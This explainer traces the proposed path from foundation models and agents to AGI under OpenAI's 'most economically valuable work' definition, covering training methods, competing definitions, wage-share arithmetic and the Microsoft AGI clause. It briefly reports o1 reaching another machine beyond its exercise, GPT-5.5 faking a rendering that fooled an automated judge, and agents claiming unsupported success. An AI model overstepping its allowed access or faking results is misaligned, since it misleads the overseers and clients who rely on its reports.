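# From Foundation Models to AGI That Does Most Economically Valuable Work

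## What is the proposed path from foundation models to AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a very wide range of tasks, not just one, such as playing chess or sorting mail. Definitions vary, but one of the most widely used is OpenAI's economic definition, under which AGI exists when AI systems can outperform people at most economically valuable work.

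Many developers expect to reach AGI by extending foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They turn these models into agents, which carry out whole tasks instead of answering questions about them, and they put related models into robots. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

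### How foundation models learn

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the output. What counts as an improvement depends on the kind of model.

For a large language model (LLM), it means better predictions of text. Developers collect web pages, books and computer code and cut them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of this text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the text is an invoice that runs "12 chairs at $40 each, total $" and the next token is "480". The training program calculates the model's error, usually as minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "480". A probability of 2% gives an error of about 3.9, and a probability of 90% gives an error of about 0.1. The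 program then works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts them all slightly to make "480" more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Training a model to predict the next word can give it a great deal of general knowledge, because that knowledge improves its predictions. For example, a model that can multiply will predict invoices better than one that can't, so a model can learn multiplication without being taught it directly. The same applies to grammar, chemistry and the order of the French kings.

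Software generates text by picking one of the likely tokens, adding it to the text and running the model again. An LLM at this stage only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, ratings of its answers and problems whose solutions a program can check, until it follows instructions and works through a problem before answering.

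A diffusion model produces images, video or other data by removing noise step by step. In training, a program takes a picture, say of a dog on a beach, and adds random speckle to it, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to leave only static. The model receives the noisy picture, the noise level and usually a caption, and estimates the noise. The program recorded the noise it added, so it can measure the error and adjust the model's weights, much as it does with text. To make a new picture, software starts from pure static and applies the model repeatedly. Each pass removes part of the estimated noise, and the caption guides what the picture shows. After some tens of passes, the static has become a new picture of a dog. The method also works for sound and for the movements of a robot arm.

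Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 to describe the role a model plays, regardless of how it works internally. Under the older approach, a company that wanted a spam filter and a translation tool trained two models, each on examples that people had prepared for that purpose. LLMs and diffusion models learn mostly from material that people made for other reasons. Developers can use nearly all of this material because it already contains the correct answers, such as the next word in a text or the original picture before noise was added. The trained model is not finished for any particular job, and other people build on it. One LLM can be used in a customer service line, a programming tool and a tutoring app.

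### From answering to acting

If someone wants a tennis court for Saturday morning, a chatbot can list nearby courts, explain how to reserve one and draft an email to the club, but the person still has to make the booking. An agent opens the club's website, finds that the ten o'clock slot is taken, tries eleven, fills in the form and asks for approval before it pays. Fried reported that OpenAI's video demonstration of GPT-6 Astra included this errand, while the model also formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game.

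The model may be the same in both cases. It becomes an agent partly through further training and partly through the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold sends the model the goal and the current contents of the screen. The model outputs an action, such as clicking a button. The scaffold performs the click and sends back the new screen. This repeats until the model outputs that the job is done or the scaffold stops it.

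OpenAI designed Astra to work through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does, without a purpose-built connection to each program (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This matters for the economic definition of AGI because office work relies on many programs that have no such connection.

An agent can also take steps that nobody spelled out. In 2024 OpenAI gave its model o1 a security exercise that involved breaking into a piece of software, but the software had stopped running. The model scanned the network, found another machine and got the information it needed from there, according to Axios (*Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, 2024). This persistence makes an agent more useful, but it also means that people need to monitor what the agent does.

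### The definition and where it came from

The economic definition dates from April 2018, when OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. The Charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI in passing as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. The promise would typically take effect when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Applying it requires knowing what would count as success, but the Charter gives no test for whether a system can do "most economically valuable work" and doesn't say whether that includes manual work.

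*AGI*, a briefing from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, traces an early definition of AGI based on usefulness to Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud described systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a new legal structure, OpenAI LP, so that it could raise more capital. On the day of the announcement, two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, restated the mission in *The OpenAI Mission*. They defined AGI as "automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", replacing "highly autonomous" with "automated". They gave no reason for the change and may not have meant anything by it, but "automated" is the weaker word, since a dishwasher is automated without being highly autonomous. Elsewhere in the post, though,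 they asked readers to imagine a computer system working "with minimal human input", which implies most of the same autonomy. They also compared AGI to a hyper-effective company, an image OpenAI used again five years later for the top level of its scale of progress.

By 2024, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology depended, in principle, on how OpenAI's board interpreted the definition of AGI. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that, under OpenAI's rules at the time, the board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licenses covered only technology from before that point.

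OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since put less weight on the term. In the summer of 2025 he called AGI "not a super-useful term", Fortune (2025) reported. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeated the mission without defining AGI, and used the word twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and a month later Franzen quoted its definition of AGI as the company's long-sought goal. People disagree about how to read nearly every word of that definition, especially "most".

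### The path as a chain of claims

The case for getting from today's models to the threshold comes down to four claims, each of which leans on the one before.

1. Broad training gives a model general knowledge. A network that predicts text from every field has to absorb much of what people in those fields know.
2. Further training and tools give it agency. The model learns to plan, act, check the result and continue, and the scaffold gives it something to act with.
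3. Agents take over screen work, which is paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer.
4. Robot models extend this to physical work, which is paid work that requires moving, handling or being present among things and people. Developers train related foundation models to take in camera images and instructions and to output movements.

METR uses the term AGI for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, even on difficult projects that last months. Under that definition, the path ends with work done on a computer, and AGI might later help bring about general-purpose robots. The Charter's definition doesn't exclude physical work, so anyone who uses it has to ask how much of the economy's valuable work is physical.

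Some developers expect the chain to speed itself up, because AI research is largely screen work. If agents can do a good part of it, better agents should follow sooner, and perhaps better robots too. In *Built for broad benefit*, a plan for OpenAI, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), put an automated AI researcher first among its three main goals. They thought that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028. Altman had already sketched a physical counterpart in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025. People would build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots would then run the mines, trucks and factories needed to build more robots, chip plants and data centers.

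### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale for measuring progress along its proposed path to AGI. Executives and other senior leaders had created the scale and considered it a work in progress, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished. The descriptions below draw on that report and the wording in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024).

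| Level | Name | What a system at this level can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Take actions on a user's behalf, for several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Aid in invention |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

The lower three levels follow the chain closely, from knowledge to reasoning to action. The upper two cover invention and management. No level is devoted to robots, and an organization that works only on screens could satisfy level 5. The order is also open to question, since many people can run errands for several days but can't solve doctoral-level problems. Goldman noted at the time that none of the five levels is labeled AGI. A reader could place it at level 4, level 5, or a future level 6.

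OpenAI told its staff that it was at level 1 and close to level 2. Two months later it released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and Altman said this took the company to the beginning of level 2. He added that the move from level 1 had taken a while, but that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly", Axios reported. In January 2025 he was still citing the levels. He conceded that some people would call each level AGI, and said the hope was to have something more specific than a yes-or-no question, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. This fits a wider change at OpenAI, which came to describe AGI as a continuous process with no single breakthrough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

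OpenAI's leaders later made less use of the numbered scale. In his June 2025 post, Altman gave dates instead, writing that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, systems that reach novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and robots that do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first two follow the order of levels 3 and 4, and robots, which the scale left out, come last. The plan that Altman and Pachocki published in June 2026 leaves out the levels and divides OpenAI's history into three phases: research, then products, then making advanced AI abundant and easy to use. Its other two goals are to accelerate the economy and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They also wrote that entirely automating everything "is not the future we want", so OpenAI's leaders now distinguish what AI could do from what they want it to do.

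### Where the chain could break

Training on more text might stop improving models before they reason as flexibly as people do. In 2024, according to Axios, skeptics expected the cost, energy use and data needs of ever-larger LLMs to exceed developers' resources before models reached that point. METR describes a disagreement over whether a few more years of scaling (more computing power, more data, larger models) will be enough to reach AGI, or whether it needs a fundamentally new approach.

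A model could have enough knowledge for a job but not enough agency. It may be able to do each step of a long task and still fail to carry out the whole task. It may also lack continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements from experience after deployment, as employers expect new hires to do.

AI systems that do well in demonstrations may not do as well at paid computer work. Fried noted at Astra's launch that it remained to be seen whether Astra could perform advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors. For physical work, the doubts are about training data, because the web has far less data on robot movements than text, and about how long machines take to build and maintain.

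Employers might also be slow to use agents that work. Altman predicted that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. A year later, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* Slow adoption would not by itself show that the systems fall short of the threshold, because the Charter's definition concerns what they can do. But it would make it harder to tell whether they meet it, because there would be no evidence of how well agents would do the work they aren't given.

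## What would count as doing most economically valuable work?

Whether AI systems meet OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on what "most", "work" and "outperform" mean, and on whether a system has to do the work or only be able to do it. People read the definition differently, so even good evidence about what the systems can do wouldn't settle the question. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that when Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither specified a definition or a test.

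### Most of what?

Suppose a clinic employs one surgeon at $400,000 a year and nine clerks at $40,000 each, all working the same hours. An AI system can do everything the clerks do and nothing the surgeon does. It can do 90% of the jobs and hours, but these account for only 47% of the wages, because the clerks earn $360,000 of the $760,000 payroll. If the surgeon's work divides into twelve kinds of task and the clerks' into six others, the system can do a third of them. Whether it can do most of the clinic's work therefore depends on whether work is measured by jobs, hours, wages or tasks.

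Counting whole jobs gives odd results when AI can do part of every job. A system that could do 90% of each person's tasks, but always needed someone for the rest, would score 90% by tasks and zero by jobs. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes an older proposal that did use jobs as the unit. Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test" based on the jobs people hold.

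Wages fit the phrase "economically valuable" best because they are what someone pays for the work. They are still only a rough guide, since they leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, and depend on scarcity and bargaining power as well as on how useful the work is.

### Today's work or the work that remains

More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture. Machines now do most of that work, which means they already outperform humans at most of the economically valuable work in that older economy. Combine harvesters and other farm machines are not AGI, so the definition needs a date, or at least a rule about which economy's work to count.

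One possible rule is to measure AI's share of valuable work after the economy has adjusted to it. When machines took over farming, food became cheap and people moved into other jobs, and farm machinery now accounts for a small part of what the economy produces. Under this rule, AI would reach the threshold only when it did more than half of the valuable work in the adjusted economy. Wages would then make up much less than half of national income.

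AI's share of spending can understate how much work it does, because prices fall when machines do the work. Suppose customers spend $46 of every $100 on computer work and $54 on physical work. AI then takes over all the computer work and cuts its price by 90%. If customers buy the same amount as before, they spend $4.60 on computer work, which is only 8% of their new total of $58.60. Customers would probably buy more computer work at that price, which would raise the figure, but it could stay well below half. Farm machinery's small share of the modern economy similarly understates how much it mattered.

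Counting today's work at today's prices avoids this problem, but fifty years of ordinary software could gradually automate more than half of today's tasks without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived. The Charter's wording would allow that software to count as AGI, because it refers to "systems" in the plural and doesn't require any one of them to be general. A more sensible definition would count the work people do shortly before the AI arrives, and require one system, or a few closely related ones, to do most of it. A combine harvester would fail that test because it can only harvest crops.

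### Better than whom, and at what price?

Read literally, "outperform" means doing better than people, so a system that only equals them falls short. But employers would have good reason to use a system that matched their staff and cost less. The difficulty also depends on which people the system has to beat, since outperforming the typical bookkeeper is much easier than outperforming the best one in the city.

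The Charter has no condition on cost. Suppose a translator charges $300 for a contract, and an AI system produces an equally good translation using $2,000 of computing. The system can do the work, but customers would still hire the translator. Speed raises a similar problem. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, pointed out that a system that took six hours to book a flight would probably be far less useful to people than one that took a minute.

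*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and affordably than people. That is a much higher standard than the Charter's, which covers only "most" of the work and sets no limit on cost. A system could outperform people years before it did so cheaply enough to make human labor obsolete.

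### Able to do the work, or doing it

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", liked that the economic definition focuses on what a system achieves, regardless of how it works internally, and offers economic value as a possible measure. They criticized it for implying that a system must be deployed before it counts as AGI. They argued that a demonstration should be enough, because legal, ethical or social obstacles can keep a capable system out of a job. For example, a system might outperform pharmacists in every trial while the law still required a pharmacist to approve each prescription.

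Other definitions are based on economic effects rather than ability. METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and a 10% growth rate for the world economy. These are easier to check than a claim about ability, but AI could be capable enough for years before the profits or growth appeared. A company can also make large profits from a product that isn't general.

### How much of the economy is screen work?

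US employment data show how much depends on the choice of reading. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used government-sponsored surveys of workers to classify nearly 1,000 occupations. They ruled out an occupation as doable at home if it met any of 15 conditions, such as if its workers mostly worked outdoors every day, used email less than once a month, or rated handling and moving objects as very important. They then combined the results with figures on employment and pay.

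"How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?" found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Those jobs tend to pay more, so they accounted for 46% of wages, assuming the same hours in every occupation. The share of jobs that people could do from home was 100% in computer and mathematical occupations and 97% in legal ones, but 5% among healthcare practitioners and zero in construction.

Suppose that all work in these jobs is screen work, and that an AI system can do 80% of it, measured by pay. The system would then cover 0.80 × 46%, or about 37% of US wages. (These jobs also make up about 37% of US jobs, but the match is a coincidence.) Even a system that could do all of this work, including that of nearly every programmer and lawyer in the country, would cover only 46% of wages and less than half of jobs.

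The estimates are probably too high in one respect, because Dingel and Neiman counted 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work from home, since many schools were teaching remotely at the time. Leaving teachers out would lower the share of jobs by about six percentage points, to roughly 31%. A person can teach six-year-olds over video, but it's doubtful that an AI system could do the whole job that way. On the other hand, 14% of employment was in occupations ruled out by only one condition, most often that dealing directly with the public was important. Some of that work, such as answering customers' questions, could be done on a screen.

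The larger omission is screen work inside jobs that people can't do from home. Nurses update records, builders prepare quotes and restaurant managers draw up schedules. Dingel and Neiman classified whole occupations, so their figures don't show how much of this work there is. Let *s* be its share of the pay in those jobs, which account for the other 54% of wages. All screen work then makes up 46% + (54% × *s*) of wages. The table shows the effect of made-up values of *s*.

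| Screen tasks as a share of pay in other jobs (*s*) | Wages covered if AI can do 80% of all screen work | Wages covered if AI can do all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 46% |
| 10% | 41% | 51% |
| 20% | 45% | 57% |
| 40% | 54% | 68% |

A system that could do all screen work would pass the halfway mark if screen tasks made up 7.4% of the pay in other jobs. If it succeeded 80% of the time, they would need to make up about 31%. AI could therefore reach the threshold without robots only if we count tasks rather than whole jobs. Counting tasks is arguably fairer to the AI, but it can overstate what an employer would save, since a hospital would still need its nurses even if they no longer had to update records.

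The figures also depend on the country. Using the same classification abroad, Dingel and Neiman found that people could do fewer than 25% of jobs from home in Mexico and Turkey, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. In countries with incomes below a third of the US level, the share may be half that in the US. A count of the world's jobs, which fits the Charter's reference to "humans", would therefore give physical work more weight than a US count.

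### Definitions that leave out physical work

Many definitions of AGI cover only cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues argued that physical skills make a system more general but shouldn't be required, while the ability to learn new skills should be. Their levels compare a system's performance on most cognitive tasks with that of people who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of literate adults who are fluent in English.

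| Level | Name | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging AGI | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent AGI | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert AGI | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Exceptional AGI | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Artificial superintelligence | Better than everyone |

"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 as of September 2023. Those models could write short essays and simple code at level 2, but the overall rating depends on performance across most tasks. The paper matched OpenAI's definition most closely to level 4. Level 2 is also defensible, since a system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults does at least as well as half the people it might replace.

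Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because the company had closed its robotics division in 2021. That inference was reasonable in 2023, but it looks weaker now that Altman has included robots in his forecasts.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and worked on the Levels paper, has proposed a lower bar. In the podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (Google DeepMind, 2025), he discussed "minimal AGI", which The Decoder summarized as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically can. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. To test for minimal AGI, Legg would first give a system a broad set of typical human tasks. If it passed them all, teams of people with full access to the system would spend months looking for a task it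 failed.

A system could pass Legg's test and still be unable to do much specialized work, since most people can't audit a bank or design a bridge. Another system could earn a great deal of money by doing the work of every tax lawyer, but it would not be a minimal AGI if it couldn't follow the plot of a film. The economic definition would count its tax work regardless of that failure.

Google DeepMind's definition is closer to full AGI. In September 2026, its new DeepMind Institute defined AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had already proposed a way to measure these capabilities by dividing cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give the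 same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education, then report the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty. A system above the median on nine faculties but below it on the tenth would still have a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues also warned that these tests can't replace trials on real work, which are better suited to predicting economic effects.

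METR's working definition still focuses on work but excludes physical tasks. In the US example, it would require AI to do nearly all the work behind that 46% of wages at an expert level, along with the non-physical tasks in other jobs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) treats the remaining work as a separate goal, "physical AGI". To reach it, a robot would have to apply its skills to tasks, objects and surroundings that its training didn't cover, so getting better at loading the same dishwasher wouldn't count as progress.

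### Scoring abilities one by one

Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and turned this definition into a score from 0% to 100%. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and many narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people.

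Each ability has several parts. Mathematics, for example, has 2% each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 earned full marks for arithmetic, half marks for algebra and probability, and nothing for geometry or calculus. People grade the answers, so two graders may reach somewhat different totals.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
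| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for long-term memory storage are the most important result for paid work. This part of the test measures whether a system can learn something new and keep it, much as continual learning requires. Developers can partly compensate by giving a model a very long text to work from, such as all of a company's code. Hendrycks and colleagues considered this inefficient and expected it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They also warned that the total score can mislead, because a system could score 90% with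 a zero for memory storage and still be severely limited by its "amnesia". They therefore recommended reporting all ten scores.

The scorecard is a poor guide to the share of work that AI can do, and its creators didn't intend it as one. It leaves out physical skills and the specialized know-how that many jobs require. GPT-5 also already had full marks in mathematics, so no later advance in mathematics could raise the score, however much money it was worth. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the scorecard still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published totals don't describe current models.

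### AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the link between AGI and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was far too vague for a contract on that scale.

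In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* described the test as an addition to a definition much like the one in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI's systems would have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the maximum returns owed to its early investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

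The passage Willison quotes from The Information refers to systems with "the ability to generate" those profits. On that wording, OpenAI might not have needed to earn the money first, and someone would still have had to judge what its systems could do. The amount had more to do with OpenAI's finances than with AI. If OpenAI had promised its early investors half as much, the bar for AGI would have been half as high. Hendrycks and colleagues objected that narrow technologies, such as the iPhone, can also be very profitable.

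It also mattered who decided whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI, which alone could declare AGI, would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025). A new agreement in October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2025), it would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so a declaration would no longer cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's best technology.

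The panel arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged, but on April 27 they announced new terms. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total. These payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft would keep its license to models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same.

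## How is a foundation model turned into an agent?

Developers turn a foundation model into an agent by training it further, in stages that increasingly resemble real work, and then running it inside a scaffold. OpenAI and Anthropic publish few details of their training, but Chinese developers often publish more. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes the stages for one large model.

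### From predicting text to following instructions

GLM-5 trained on 28.5 trillion tokens before instruction training. Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, used 27 trillion of them, and most of the rest went into a middle stage on longer documents. This stage raised GLM-5's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens to about 200,000. Agents need this space to hold their instructions, the files they have read and a record of what they have done. The middle stage also added text about carrying out tasks, including about 10 million software problems paired with proposed fixes, and artificial records of agents at work.

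In instruction training, the model learns from examples of good responses. It still predicts the next token, but the text is now a conversation, a worked problem or a record of an agent using tools. Some agent records contain mistakes that the agent later corrected. Zhipu's team left the mistakes in but didn't train the model to predict them, so it could learn to correct mistakes without learning to make them.

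A model trained only to imitate examples has little chance of becoming better than whoever wrote them, and the examples rarely cover the exact situations that the model's own mistakes lead to. Reinforcement learning lets the model learn by practice instead.

### Attempt, score, update

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training software changes the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. In the part of its training devoted to reasoning, GLM-5 made 32 attempts at each problem, and each attempt scored 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The software then compared each score with the rest of the group:

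advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 8 of the 32 attempts are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, roughly in proportion to these numbers. The updated model then makes new attempts.

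The training signal doesn't identify which steps mattered, so when a successful attempt includes a pointless detour, the update makes the detour more likely too. Over many thousands of attempts, though, pointless steps appear in failures about as often as in successes, so the updates to them largely cancel out.

If all 32 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time. Zhipu chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models could solve.

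For an agent, an attempt is a whole sequence of observations and actions. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that operates software through its screen. According to the report, training on complete attempts can make the model better at recovering from errors, keeping track of what it has done and finishing the task, none of which shows up in a single response. But complete attempts are slow to run. In one experiment, *PEARL* (2026) trained a small model on software problems, and the attempts took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many processors as the weight updates had.

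### Why code improves fastest

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. In software tasks, a program can often score the agent's code automatically by running it against a set of tests. Zhipu's team built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software projects. Mathematics problems with known answers can be scored in much the same way.

A report for a client has no such test. *GLM-5* uses several kinds of score for general tasks, each with a weakness. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what someone can write down. A model trained to give scores is consistent, but the model in training can learn superficial tricks that earn high scores. A language model that writes an evaluation is harder to trick, but its scores vary more. *GLM-5* recommends combining all of them.

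Automated judges can accept work that people would reject. This happened on the Remote Labor Index, a test in which agents attempt real freelance projects and people compare the results with a professional's. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described an automated judge that its researchers had adjusted to match human verdicts on four earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. If developers trained an agent using a judge that didn't open the file, they would reward the agent for faking the picture.

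### Practice offices

Developers are building simulated workplaces to make office work easier to check. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, covers methods that recalculate a finished spreadsheet to check its results or test whether a plan meets the business's constraints. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining mechanical checks with judged criteria for documents, spreadsheets and presentations. In the scoring system of *Agent-R²* (2026), the judge receives both a spreadsheet's formulas and a picture of its pages, so a table with correct numbers can lose points for an unreadable layout.

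*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, is the largest of these efforts with published details. It generated 64,888 practice environments, mostly with AI agents. One agent builds a folder of files and the tools for a task, a second writes the scoring program, and a third runs the environment to look for faults and sends it back for repair.

Each environment also has a simulated user, a model with private information about what the client wants. The simulated user reads drafts, answers questions and sometimes changes the files. For example, it might replace the sales table after the agent has written half the report. The agent then has to work out which of its conclusions no longer hold. Real clients often make changes like this, and a test with fixed instructions can't prepare a model for them.

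The score multiplies the result of mechanical checks by a language model's assessment. With equal weights, it is the square root of their product. A report that passes every mechanical check (1.0) but is poorly reasoned (0.25) scores 0.5, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.63. A zero on either part makes the whole score zero. An agent therefore can't get a high score with a correctly formatted file full of nonsense.

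Zou and colleagues recorded 77,729 attempts by agents to complete tasks and kept about a third of them. They threw out attempts in which the agent claimed success without evidence, but kept those in which it hit an error and recovered. Training on some of the remaining attempts, followed by reinforcement learning in 2,873 environments, raised the average scores of three Qwen models on six tests of agent work by 4.1 to 8.7 points. The smallest model also improved in a scaffold that wasn't used to collect the training data, which suggests that it had learned more than the quirks of particular software.

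These tasks were still short. The median attempt that passed the filter had 10 steps that used tools, and only 1.2% had more than 40. A project that takes an employee a month would need far more steps.

### The scaffold

The trained model still only outputs text, so it needs a scaffold to carry out actions. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* calls this the "harness" and describes it as ordinary computer code that is typically not AI. The scaffold runs the model in a loop. In each round, the model writes some reasoning and then requests an action, and the scaffold adds the result to the context. Every action passes through the scaffold, which can block it or ask a person to approve it.

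Tools make up for some of the model's weaknesses. A model can predict the sum of 400 expenses one token at a time, but it is less likely to make a mistake if it writes a one-line program and the scaffold runs it. Web search lets it look up facts from after its training.

When a program has no purpose-built connection, agents rely on computer use, in which each observation is a screenshot and each action is a click at a given position or some typed text. The Center for AI Safety gave agents a complete Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications to use this way, and up to 24 hours per project. Computer use works with almost anything a person can operate, but it's slow, since copying a column of figures may take dozens of clicks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in the company's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on one computer-use test, compared with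 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A long task eventually fills the context window. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. Each summary can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed, so the agent may try that fix again. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI also offers compaction to developers who build their own agents.

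Notes don't change the model's weights, so they are not the same as continual learning. An agent can check last week's notes and see that the finance department wants dates in European format, but someone has to keep the notes, and the agent has to find the right one.

A scaffold can also run a second agent as a critic. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work. Its critic opens the finished files, compares them with the client's brief and sends them back for revision until it approves the work or the money runs out. The Center reported that the critic improved results but didn't say by how much.

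### An office task from start to finish

Suppose a manager asks an agent to work out how much the company owes its paper supplier at the end of March and draft an email confirming the amount. The invoices are in a folder, and the payments are in an old accounting program that other software can't connect to.

1. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools. The model reasons that it needs the invoices and the payments, and asks for the names of the files in the folder.
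2. The scaffold returns 41 file names. The model writes a short program to add up the invoices, and the scaffold runs it. The total is $61,300.
3. The scaffold takes a screenshot of the accounting program. The model outputs a click on what looks like the export button, but the next screenshot shows a print window. The model cancels it, clicks the right button, types in the dates and gets a list of payments totaling $52,900.
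4. Subtracting the payments leaves $8,400. Before writing the email, the agent looks for something to check this against and finds the supplier's latest statement, which puts the debt at $7,150.
5. The difference is $1,250. The agent searches the invoices for that amount and finds it twice, once in an original invoice and once in a scan of the same invoice under another name. Leaving out the scan brings the invoices to $60,050 and the debt to $7,150, which matches the statement.
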